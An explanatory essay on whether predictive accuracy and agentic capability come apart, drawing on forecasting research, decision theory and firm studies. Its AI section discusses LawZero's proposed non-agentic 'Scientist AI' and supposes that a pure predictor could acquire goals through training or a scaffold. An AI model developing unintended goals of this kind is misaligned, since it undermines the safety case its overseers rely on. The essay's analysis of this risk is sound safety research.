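# Does predictive accuracy come apart from agentic capability in humans and machines?

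## Prediction, agency and the ways they could come apart

Prediction is the ability of a person or machine to say how likely something is. Agentic capability is the ability to achieve goals that take several steps in an environment that responds, such as winning a contract, repairing an engine or getting a large program to run. Someone can be good at one and bad at the other, even though planning requires anticipating what will happen next. A careful judge of probabilities can be hopeless at running a company, and some people do well in business with a poor sense of the odds. The relation between the two abilities now matters in practice because some artificial intelligence researchers want to build systems that predict very well and pursue no goals. Whether that is possible depends first on what each ability consists of.

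### Scoring forecasts

A forecast is the probability someone gives an event before the outcome is known. A single forecast is nearly impossible to grade. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good, because three in ten such days should be dry. Grading takes many forecasts, and two properties matter. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events a forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

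The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and perfect forecasts score 0.

Ann and Ben each forecast the same 100 events, of which 40 happen. Ann gives every event a 40% chance. Her squared error is 0.36 on each of the 40 events that happen and 0.16 on each of the other 60, for an average of 0.24. Ben gives 60 of the events a 20% chance, and 12 of them happen. He gives the remaining 40 a 70% chance, and 28 of them happen. His average squared error is 0.18. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts are informative, because Ann's don't indicate which events are more likely.

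The Brier score splits exactly into parts that show this. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, writes the score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. A third forecaster, Carl, sorts the questions exactly as Ben does but says 0% where Ben says 20%, and 100% where Ben says 70%.

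| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (always 40%) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ben (20% or 70%) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Carl (0% or 100%) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Carl knows as much as Ben about which events are likelier, but his overconfidence cancels the benefit of that knowledge. He gets the same score as Ann, who knows nothing about any particular question.

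In practice, calibration can also improve while accuracy falls. Resin re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers, which replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency of the outcome among predictions with similar probabilities. On a set of images in 100 categories, the method cut average miscalibration by more than 90%, but the share of images labelled correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Good calibration is therefore little indication of how often a system's answers are correct.

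A Brier score is also hard to interpret without knowing the questions behind it. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will succeed, points out that a forecaster who always gives the overall rate *q* scores *q*(1 − *q*). At a rate of 40%, that is 0.24, the same as Ann's score. At a rate of 5%, it is under 0.05, which looks far better than Ben's score but takes no insight. Published scores also use two different scales. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues add the squared error for "no" to the squared error for "yes", so a 75% forecast of an event that happened scores 0.125, compared with 0.0625 on the scale used above.

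The Brier score has one further property that makes it fit for testing people and machines: it is a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what they believe. Winkler and Murphy had already defined the idea in 1968, according to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026). The algebra is short. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*, the expected score is

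*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The forecaster's report does not affect the first term on the right, and the second term is smallest when *r* equals *p*. Scoring forecasts by their plain distance from the outcome would instead reward exaggeration, because someone who believes the probability is 70% can expect an error of 0.42 if they report 70% but only 0.30 if they report 100%.

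### Choosing an action

An agent is a person or system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. Decision theory has a standard rule for doing this well. For each available action, multiply the probability of every possible outcome, given that action, by the value of that outcome, and add up the products. Then take the action with the highest sum. The philosopher Brad Armendt gives the version that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, in which the value of an action *A* with possible consequences *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on is

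*V*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*C*ᵢ given *A*) × *V*(*A* and *C*ᵢ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the rule with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose passing is worth 100 to the student, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and the chance of passing is 80% with study and 50% without. Studying then has an expected value of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and not studying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the student should study.

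Now suppose that a perfectly calibrated forecaster tells the student only that he has a 65% chance of passing. The forecast is accurate, but it does not help him decide whether to study, because for that he needs to compare his chance of passing if he studies with his chance if he does not. The student in the encyclopedia's example makes a related mistake when he reasons that studying is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He forgets that studying changes his chance of passing.

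A forecast is enough for some decisions, but others require knowing what an action will cause. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a person who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella with a policymaker who faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. Umbrellas have no effect on rain, so the chance of rain is the only probability the first decision needs. The policymaker has to know whether dancing causes rain, and a rain forecast doesn't help with that, however accurate it is. *Everything Is Prediction* (Polson, Sokolov and Soyer, 2026) makes large claims for prediction, but it explicitly says that a model can predict an outcome from a factor without justifying an intervention on that factor.

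The rule also requires values, which forecasts don't provide. If passing is worth only 20 to the student, studying scores 6 and not studying scores 10, so not studying becomes the better choice even though every probability stays the same. The student also needs a list of options. Entrants in a forecasting contest are given the questions, but a student who never thinks of asking a friend for help can't weigh that option, however good their probabilities are. Finally, the student has to carry out the choice, and may decide to study but then spend the evening on the phone. Small lapses compound in longer tasks, so someone who completes each step with 95% reliability gets through ten steps in a row only about 60% of the time.

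### Agency as a matter of degree

Most things have some of this but not all of it, so Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree, with three components. They work at LawZero, which is trying to build a predictor without goals. Their scheme serves that project, but it is also useful outside it.

In this scheme, *affordances* are the range of actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Even a classifier meets this definition if it gives double weight to a particular class, though not if it simply learns to match its data. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning from what one knows.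 A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. An earlier statement of the scheme, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), reserved the word for entities that can make choices in all three senses. The graded version fits real systems better, since most of them have some degree of all three.

These components correspond fairly well to the rule of choice. Affordances supply the options and much of the means of carrying them out, goal-directedness supplies the values, and intelligence supplies the probabilities. Predictive skill is therefore part of intelligence, which is only one component of agency. An agent can use nearly anything a predictor knows, but preferences about how events turn out have no obvious use in prediction. On the face of it, accurate predictors that achieve little should be easier to find than successful agents that predict poorly.

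Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one component greatly reduces the danger, and that a highly intelligent, goal-directed system with no affordances "cannot affect the world". That is true of a system whose output nobody reads, but once people act on a forecast, issuing it is an affordance, so a useful predictor always has at least one. The argument that such a predictor is safe therefore depends mainly on it not being goal-directed.

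### Four questions that people run together

The claim that prediction "comes apart" from agency can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The claim that predictive accuracy and agentic capability are separate can be about individuals. The question is then whether the better forecasters in a group of people, or in a set of AI models, also achieve more, and how closely the two are correlated. The correlation will almost certainly be imperfect, if only because every test contains some noise, so how far it falls short matters far more than whether it does. Even a very high correlation would not show that the skills are inseparable. For example, children who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at reading, but a pocket calculator can do arithmetic without being able to read.

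Even within one person or system, accurate forecasts may not lead to success, because the fault may lie in another part of how decisions are made. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines this problem in medicine, where models predict how patients will fare. If a model gives a group of patients poor odds and doctors withhold treatment for that reason, the patients do badly and the model's predictions still look accurate. The paper concludes that hospitals should monitor changes in treatment and patient outcomes, and pay less attention to predictive performance.

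Another question is whether engineers can build one ability without the other. Averages over existing people or models cannot rule this out, and a single working example would prove it possible. The most discussed proposal is LawZero's Scientist AI, for which *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence events. The distinction is sound, since a detective can foresee a burglary without wanting to commit one, but whether training can reliably produce a system of the first kind is a much harder question.

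Finally, a pure predictor may not remain one. It could develop goals in training without anyone intending it, or its owner could add them afterwards. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that a language model trained only to model human text can easily become goal-directed through further training or through a *scaffold*, which is ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory, repeated calls or rules for acting. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor inside an agentic system. Someone deciding whether to build a predictor for safety needs a good answer to this problem as well as to the engineer's question, because separating prediction from agency offers little protection if the separation ends as soon as a customer connects a scaffold.

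### A weather model and a thermostat

In one sense the engineer's question is easy to answer, because machines with one ability and hardly any of the other are already common. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. Google DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore, as Meszaros reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). One storm is weak evidence, but by September the model had already been more accurate on storm tracks in 2026 than the US National Hurricane Center's own forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The National Hurricane Center's *Verification 2025* shows only a slight lead for the model the year before, and only at short range. The model can provide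 an extra day of warning, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), but it takes no action itself, and officials and residents decide how to use the day.

A thermostat is the reverse case, because it can hold a room at 20 degrees for years without forecasting anything. Whether it counts as an agent is a matter of taste. *Agents and Devices* (2018) places it on the borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" describe it about equally simply. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a sharper test, which is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The thermostat fails this test. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines wiring one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. As the room cools, the thermostat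 keeps the air conditioner running, which makes the room colder still. Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known of the change. The device therefore works because its designers anticipated the effects of its actions.

We can therefore learn little about more general agents from the thermostat. It controls one quantity with one switch, in surroundings that its designer understood beforehand. A system that has to reach many kinds of goal in unfamiliar conditions cannot rely on a designer to make all its predictions in advance. Levine describes a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a predictive model of their environment.

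The weather model is also a special case. It answers a narrow set of questions about the physical world, and a hurricane does not change course because of a forecast. A general predictor would face questions about elections, companies and wars, where the people involved may read its answer and act on it. To answer well, it would have to represent how people scheme and plan, and perhaps how they would react to the forecast itself. On hard questions, it would also have to choose what to look up and which lines of reasoning to follow, and such choices are made in pursuit of a goal. The weather model has to do none of this, though these demands do not show that a general predictor must become an agent.

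## Measuring forecasting skill in people

A person forecasting elections and wars has to decide what to read, whom to believe and when to change their mind, which a weather model does not. Until the 2010s it was unclear whether anyone was reliably good at this kind of forecasting. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts between 1987 and 2003, and that all of them did worse than simple algorithms. Some scholars attributed successful political forecasts to luck. If they were right, a forecaster's good score on one set of questions would not predict their score on the next.

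### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up a four-year forecasting tournament for five university teams. It chose the questions and judged the teams by Brier score. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from the University of Pennsylvania. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit the victory to training, teamwork, special teams for the best forecasters and better ways of combining many people's forecasts.

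The project's volunteers needed a university degree and took about two hours of psychological and knowledge tests before they began. They forecast, for example, whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by 1 April 2012 and whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers at any time. Everyone who answered at least 25 questions in a season got the same payment, but leaderboards showed who was most accurate.

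The project also randomly assigned volunteers to training or to teams. The training, which took about an hour, taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and guard against wishful thinking. It improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%, according to Kokotajlo. Teams of about 15 people discussed the questions on a website, and their members were more accurate than people who worked alone. At the end of each year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

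### How stable the skill is

Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the volunteers made about 199 events in the first two years. On the scale used for Ann and Ben, the average volunteer scored 0.15, while someone who gave every outcome equal odds would have scored about 0.27. Because people answered different questions, the researchers compared each forecast only with other people's forecasts on the same question. After the first 25 questions closed, they picked the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. The best group stayed ahead for the rest of the two years, by about half a standard deviation on average, which is too long for luck to explain.

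How strongly one year's accuracy predicts the next year's is less certain. The usual figure is a correlation of 0.65, which Kokotajlo traces to Tetlock's popular book *Superforecasting* rather than to a research paper. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists lower figures from the same project. Forecasters' final rankings correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. When researchers split each person's questions at random into two sets, accuracy on the two sets correlated at 0.75. A random split probably gives a higher figure because both sets come from the same months. Someone who stops following the news in March will do badly on both sets, but may be following it again by the next season. The 0.65 figure is therefore probably somewhat high as an estimate of the correlation from one year to the next.

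The book also claims that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Stable skill alone is unlikely to produce that result. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.65 between years, only about 27% of the top 2% should still be there a year later. The elite teams may explain much of the gap, since superforecasters spent their second year working with the best colleagues available. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a paper by the project's researchers, concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

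### Traits and habits

Mellers and colleagues also compared each volunteer's accuracy with their test results from before the tournament, the conditions they worked in and their behaviour during the tournament. In the table, a positive correlation means that people with higher values on a measure tended to be more accurate.

| Factor | Type | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | Behaviour | 0.49 |
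| Time spent deliberating | Behaviour | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | Conditions | 0.30 |
| Finding patterns in shapes | Trait | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | Trait | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Training in probability | Conditions | 0.17 |
| Resisting tempting wrong answers | Trait | 0.15 |
| Active open-mindedness | Trait | 0.10 |
| Number of questions answered | Behaviour | −0.07 |

The paper's text gives a correlation of 0.59 between political knowledge and accuracy, but its table shows that 0.59 is the correlation between the two knowledge tests.

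The traits would probably matter more in the general population. These volunteers did about as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the test of resisting tempting answers. Differences in cleverness explain less among people who are all fairly clever. Intelligence seemed to matter less as the tournament went on. Scores on the pattern test correlated with accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice helped lower scorers catch up.

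Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together account for about 10% of the variation in accuracy. Updating and deliberation account for about 29%, and all the main factors combined account for about 41%. These shares would be somewhat lower for a new group of forecasters, because the researchers calculated them from the same people they used to fit their equations.

The researchers then built a structural model, a set of equations in which a trait can affect accuracy both directly and by changing behaviour. More intelligent and more knowledgeable people updated their forecasts more often, and frequent updaters were more accurate. In the model, updating accounts for about a third of the link between intelligence and accuracy, and the rest is direct. For political knowledge, the share is about two fifths. Teamwork also improved accuracy partly by making people deliberate longer and update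 more often. The model assumes the direction of each effect, and Mellers and colleagues accept that some could be reversed. For example, people may learn about politics by revising their forecasts.

### Effort as part of the score

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, distinguish skill, a stable ability that nobody can observe directly, from performance, which also depends on the task and the circumstances. A tournament measures performance, and some of what it rewards is closer to diligence than to foresight.

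Forecasts become easier as a question approaches its closing date, because news accumulates and possibilities drop out. A forecaster who updates in the final week therefore has an easier task than one who answered only in the first week. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question and controlled for forecasters' other advantages, frequent updaters were no more accurate than others, so their gains from updating came from returning to the question. Intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork still predicted accuracy on first forecasts, so tournament scores reflected more than persistence.

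Atanasov and Himmelstein report that people who updated their forecasts in small steps were more accurate than people who made large jumps. They also report that the size of a person's updates on one set of questions predicted their accuracy on another, with a correlation of 0.45.

Forecasters also chose their questions. Anyone who skipped a question received the average score of the other people in the same experimental group, so the best strategy was to answer only when they expected to beat that average. Mellers's team left these substitute scores out of its analysis and adjusted for how hard each question was. That adjustment removes the advantage of picking easy questions, but forecasters who pick the questions they know most about still have an advantage. Knowing when to abstain also helps identify good forecasters. In research that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, people who skipped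 questions that had no correct answer tended to be better forecasters, with a correlation of 0.46.

Some of the best forecasters spend a lot of time gathering information. One superforecaster told Kokotajlo that he spent perhaps fifteen minutes a day making forecasts and several hours reading news and listening to podcasts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that members of the elite teams were also more likely than others to share relevant news and question their teammates. These people pursued a goal over many months, competed with others, and decided each day what to focus on, which counts as agency by the definition used here. A high tournament score is therefore evidence of some agentic capability as well as good prediction, which matters when researchers use superforecasters as a benchmark for AI systems.

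### Choosing forecasters before the results are in

Accuracy takes months to measure, since nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. Himmelstein and colleagues studied how well an organiser could pick good forecasters sooner, using a later IARPA tournament in which 326 active volunteers forecast 188 questions between March and November 2018. Characteristics that an organiser can measure on the first day (intelligence, thinking style, knowledge, overconfidence, age, gender and education) together accounted for a modest 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters.

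As questions closed, track records became a better guide to forecasting skill than intelligence tests. They were still noisy because the average volunteer had answered only about 14 questions. Accuracy on the first half of the questions correlated with accuracy on the second half at only 0.36 to 0.40. The researchers measured skill better from the same records by giving extra weight to questions that separated good forecasters from bad ones, and by adjusting for how early each forecast was made. An employer could therefore use an intelligence test when candidates have no track record, but should switch to past accuracy once enough of their forecasts have resolved.

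### Intelligence and forecasts of one's own survival

Tournament entrants are unusual, and persistence affects their scores. Dawson (2025), in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations*, studied a broader group on a task where effort can make much less difference. Interviewers asked 3,946 people over 50 in England, several times between 2002 and 2019, to estimate their chances of living to a given age, such as 75 or 85. Dawson compared the answers with official life tables and measured intelligence with memory, number and word tasks.

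Dolan (2025) reports in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan* that errors were nearly 20% smaller for each additional standard deviation of IQ (15 points). ScienceBlog's *Higher IQ Predicts Better Life Decisions* gives the predicted error as 26 percentage points for someone two standard deviations below the average IQ and 12 points for someone two above it. People with lower scores were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic, and their answers varied more from one interview to the next.

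The life tables are an imperfect standard because a man who recited the figure for his age and sex would have no error, even if he ignored everything he knew about his own health. A heavy smoker with a weak heart might be right to put his chances of survival well below the table. Dawson reduced this problem by adjusting for health, lifestyle and genetic signs of long life, but nobody checked the answers against who died. The study is better evidence that intelligent people know the base rates than that they can tell who will live longer than those rates predict.

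Dawson tested whether intelligence causes the smaller errors using *Mendelian randomization*, which treats inheritance as a natural experiment. Children receive a random half of each parent's genes, and some genetic variants are associated with slightly higher intelligence. Later schooling or wealth can't change which variants a person has. Dawson found that people with more of these variants also forecast better, which makes intelligence a plausible cause.

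The method requires three assumptions. First, the variants must predict intelligence, which is easy to check. Second, they must be unrelated to anything else that affects forecasting. This is less certain, because inheritance is random only among children of the same parents. Across families, the variants may correlate with ancestry or with the kind of home that parents provide. Dawson adjusted for parents' social position, but no set of adjustments is complete. Third, the variants must affect forecasts only through intelligence. Genes that raise test scores may also affect health, patience or years of schooling, and any of these could change a person's answers about survival.

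The genetic estimate is larger than the plain association between test scores and errors. This could be because short tests measure intelligence imperfectly, so the plain association understates its effect, or because the genes also affect errors in ways that don't involve intelligence. The study makes it more likely that intelligence improves this kind of forecast, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

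### Intelligence as a common cause

IQ also predicts income, health and occupational status. In the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025), Dawson suggests that accurate expectations may be one reason. Perhaps intelligent people judge the odds better and therefore save, invest and look after themselves more sensibly. But the same pattern would appear if intelligence improved forecasting and earnings separately, without either affecting the other.

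Suppose intelligence correlates with forecasting accuracy at 0.22, as it did in the tournament, and with income at 0.30, a figure chosen for illustration. If the relationships are linear and nothing else connects forecasting with income, forecasting accuracy and income will correlate at 0.22 × 0.30, or about 0.07. In a more varied population, where both of intelligence's correlations might be 0.40, the result would be 0.16. Better forecasters would earn more on average, even though teaching someone to forecast would not raise their pay.

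The natural remedy is to compare people of equal intelligence and see whether the better forecasters among them still achieve more. But if the intelligence test is noisy, people with equal scores still differ in intelligence, and some of the spurious correlation remains. Persistence is a harder problem, because someone who returns to the same questions every week for two years probably also finishes things at work, and frequent updating predicted accuracy more strongly than any intelligence test did. A study that found superforecasters earning more would have to rule out both explanations before crediting their foresight. Such a study can also understate the benefit of foresight, since reading the news for several hours a day leaves less time for a career.

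Intelligence may also affect whether people use their forecasts. Dolan describes early evidence from Dawson and a doctoral student, Yuyuan Wang, that people with high IQs invested more for retirement if they expected to live longer, while people with low IQs showed no such relationship. If that result holds up, giving people with low IQs a better forecast of their own lifespan would do little for their savings unless they also learned to act on it.

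## Testing whether good human forecasters achieve more

If accurate expectations help people get what they want, good forecasters should achieve more than other people of equal intelligence. To test this directly, researchers would ask several thousand people to each forecast a hundred or more events and take several intelligence tests, so that noise in any one test mattered less. Participants would also write down their goals for the next ten years, because income is a poor measure of success for someone who mainly wants to paint or raise children. A decade later, the researchers would check whether good forecasters had reached more of their goals than bad forecasters who were equally intelligent and persistent.

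Nobody appears to have tested whether good forecasters achieve more, using superforecasters or any other tournament entrants. Researchers have mostly studied why superforecasters are accurate, and have paid much less attention to what they achieve elsewhere. According to the Association for Psychological Science, superforecasters were almost 30% more accurate than career intelligence agents. People can evidently make a career in intelligence without being exceptional forecasters, but the job also requires other skills, such as languages and clear writing.

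Existing tournament data would not settle the question either. If someone traced all 743 volunteers whom Mellers and colleagues analysed, a true correlation of 0.07 between accuracy and achievement would be statistically significant only about half the time. Superforecasters alone would make a worse sample, because there are few of them and they all forecast well. The Good Judgment Project assigned its training at random, which is the best way to isolate a cause, but an hour of training is unlikely to visibly affect anyone's career.

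The best substitutes are studies of firms and tests of how well people make decisions. Firms are useful because accountants measure their profits every year and managers have to form expectations before they hire or invest.

### Japanese firms and the national economy

*Firm Performance and Macro Forecast Accuracy* (Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues, 2018) uses a survey that the Japanese government sends each winter to about 2,500 companies listed in Tokyo and Nagoya. About 40% reply. Each company forecasts Japan's economic growth in the fiscal year that starts in April, and the researchers matched the answers from 1989 to 2015 with company accounts. Every company forecasts the same number, so those with unusually steady sales don't have an easier forecast to make.

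The companies seem to have acted on these forecasts. When a company expected one percentage point more growth, its employment growth the next year was about 0.24 points higher and its investment growth about 2.4 points higher. When its forecast was wrong by one point, its profit was about 8% lower. The estimates imply a loss of about 10% when the error was optimistic and 6% when it was pessimistic. In the 2018 paper, only optimistic errors were clearly associated with lower productivity, but in the version published under the same title, Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues (2020) report lower productivity after both kinds of error.

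The paper explains the losses with a simple model in which a firm buys equipment and hires workers before it knows how strong demand will be. Let *A* be the true strength of demand and *E* the strength the firm expects. If a 1% price rise loses the firm 2% of its sales, its profit is proportional to

*AE* − *E*²/2,

which is highest when *E* equals *A*. An optimistic firm pays for machines and workers it doesn't need, and a pessimistic firm has too few to meet demand. But the loss from a small mistake is also small. With *A* at 1, a perfect forecast gives 0.5, and an expectation of either 0.9 or 1.1 gives 0.495, so misjudging demand by 10% costs 1% of profit.

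An 8% loss from a one-point error about the national economy is therefore surprisingly large. Rent and other fixed costs would increase the percentage, as would stronger price competition. The error may also be a sign of other mistakes, since managers who misjudge the economy in a given year probably misjudge their own market too.

Good management could also produce both accurate forecasts and high profits. Tanaka and colleagues therefore compared each company with itself in other years, which rules out explanations based on anything about the company that stays constant. A company's average error over the previous five years did not predict its profit, but its latest error still did. Errors in forecasts for the following year had no clear relation to current profit, so low profits probably weren't making managers careless about forecasting. The loss in yen was about three times as large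 for non-exporters whose share prices reacted strongly to news about the economy as for other companies. These results make the causal explanation credible, although a change of management could still affect forecasts and profits in the same year.

However, comparing a company with itself shows only that companies do better in years when their forecasts are accurate. It doesn't show that good forecasters do better, because an accurate forecast is just as useful if it was a lucky guess. When the researchers compared companies with each other, the larger, older and more productive ones made only very slightly smaller errors. A company with twice as many employees had an average error about 0.01 percentage points smaller. Experience may not explain the advantage of age, since Tanaka and colleagues note that accurate companies may survive longer.

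### British firms and their own sales

Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?*, measured management directly, using surveys that the UK's Office for National Statistics sent out in 2017, after the Brexit vote, and in 2020, during the Covid pandemic. More than 20,000 firms gave usable answers to twelve questions about whether managers track performance, set targets and reward good work. The firms also forecast the growth of the UK economy and of their own total sales.

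The table compares firms at the 90th percentile for management with firms at the 10th. The last column adjusts for industry, location, size, age, ownership, managers' education and past variation in sales.

| What firms forecast | Average error | Advantage of well-managed firms | Advantage after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the UK economy | 5.9 points | 0.28 points | 0.14 points |
| Growth of their own turnover | 17.4 points | 3.5 points | 4.3 points |

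The advantage in forecasting turnover is substantial, about a fifth of the average error before adjustment, but management quality and the survey year together account for only about 1% of the variation in turnover errors. Most of the variation comes from things the survey did not measure, such as luck and sudden changes in a firm's market.

The advantage in forecasting the economy is less convincing. British firms were on average too pessimistic in these surveys, and well-managed firms were more optimistic than the rest, so some of the well-managed firms' accuracy may reflect optimism rather than skill. Two survey waves are too few to separate the two explanations, whereas the Japanese data cover 25 years and include costly errors in both directions.

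Bloom and colleagues also report that well-managed firms knew they were better at forecasting. Each firm gave several possible outcomes with a probability for each, and well-managed firms spread their probabilities over a narrower range. After the full set of adjustments, this difference remained for turnover but nearly disappeared for the economy, so the evidence that firms know how well they forecast applies mainly to their own sales.

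Firms with larger errors in their sales forecasts later had lower employment and profit growth, and fewer of them were still active in 2022. The difference in survival was small. About 92% of all firms survived, and an error ten points larger went with a survival rate about 0.3 percentage points lower. It is also hard to tell whether poor forecasting caused the worse results. A firm that unexpectedly loses its biggest customer will miss its sales forecast and then lay off staff, even if nobody could have made a better forecast.

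Forecasts of the national economy avoid this problem, because one firm's bad luck hardly affects national growth. Firms that made larger errors in forecasting the economy also had lower employment growth and survival, though not clearly lower profit growth. But good management may still explain both the accuracy and the success. Managers who track orders every week have better data for a forecast and also notice waste sooner. Bloom and colleagues say in a footnote that they cannot separate cause from effect, but they conclude that well-managed firms make better decisions because they forecast better. An experiment could test this claim by giving improved forecasts to a random half of firms without changing their management.

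### Decision-making competence and life outcomes

The closest evidence on individuals comes from research on decision-making competence, which Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff define in *Decision-Making Competence* (2020) as the ability to follow the principles of rational choice. They measure it with six kinds of task, which test how well people apply a stated rule for choosing between products, ignore money they can't get back, make the same choice when the wording changes, give consistent probabilities, know their peers' views, and match their confidence to their knowledge.

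In 2007, the same researchers gave these tasks to 360 adults in Pittsburgh and asked which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced, from blisters from sunburn to bankruptcy. For most outcomes, the researchers first asked whether the outcome had been possible, so that people who never flew did not get credit for never missing a flight. The correlation between competence and avoiding bad outcomes was 0.29, according to *Adult Decision Making Competence*, a summary from the University of British Columbia's business school. Competence also correlated at 0.61 with a standard test of reasoning, so intelligence may be a common cause of both competence and better outcomes.

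Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015), in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, re-examined the outcomes one by one. On average, an outcome was 7.5% less likely among people in the top half for decision-making competence. After they adjusted for age and social position, competence seemed to help most with avoiding eviction, foreclosure, school suspension, repeated speeding tickets and leaving a job within a week. Eight of the 41 outcomes were more common among people in the top half, but the difference was statistically significant only for having had over $5,000 of credit card debt and having got lost while driving.

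This is a narrow measure of achievement. Someone can avoid eviction and bankruptcy without coming close to achieving their ambitions, and the researchers would like a matching list of good outcomes. Poverty also makes some bad outcomes harder to avoid, and lower social position was associated with lower competence scores, with a correlation of about 0.5.

Results also differ on whether competence matters beyond intelligence. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues say that its link with the bad outcomes in Pittsburgh remained after adjusting for reasoning, reading ability and social position. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) found that, in a separate sample of about 200 adults at age 30, most links with family background, thinking style and risky behaviour were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for cognitive ability. A sample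 of this size can easily miss small effects, so this does not show that the links were zero.

### Whether calibration matters by itself

Only one of the six tasks measures calibration. People mark 34 statements as true or false, such as "Alcohol causes dehydration", and state their confidence in each answer, from 50% to 100%. Their score depends on the gap between their average confidence and the share they got right. A person who says 70% every time and gets 70% right scores perfectly, even though, like Ann in the earlier example, they can't say which answers are more likely to be correct. The task also tests what people know now, which may differ from how well they judge the future.

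Calibration on this task does not look like a lasting trait. Parker and colleagues tested 146 people at 19 and again at 30. Overall competence correlated at 0.50 between the two ages, but calibration correlated at −0.03. The share of correct answers and average confidence were each fairly stable, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.54. Calibration may look unstable partly because the two tests used different questions, and because the gap between confidence and accuracy is noisier than either measure alone. *Individual Differences in Overconfidence* combines several measures and finds a general overconfidence that is stable over long periods. Overconfidence may therefore be a real trait that one short quiz measures badly, in which case a link between the whole set of tasks and life outcomes is weak evidence about calibration.

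d'Astous and Glenzer examined confidence more directly in *Overconfidence, Knowledge of the Retirement Income System, and Retirement Planning*, using a survey of Canadians aged 35 and over. Overconfident people felt prepared for retirement and expected larger pensions than they were likely to get. But they were less likely to have registered retirement savings, and those who had them held much smaller balances. A bad forecast could plausibly cause a bad outcome here, because someone who expects a generous pension sees less reason to save.

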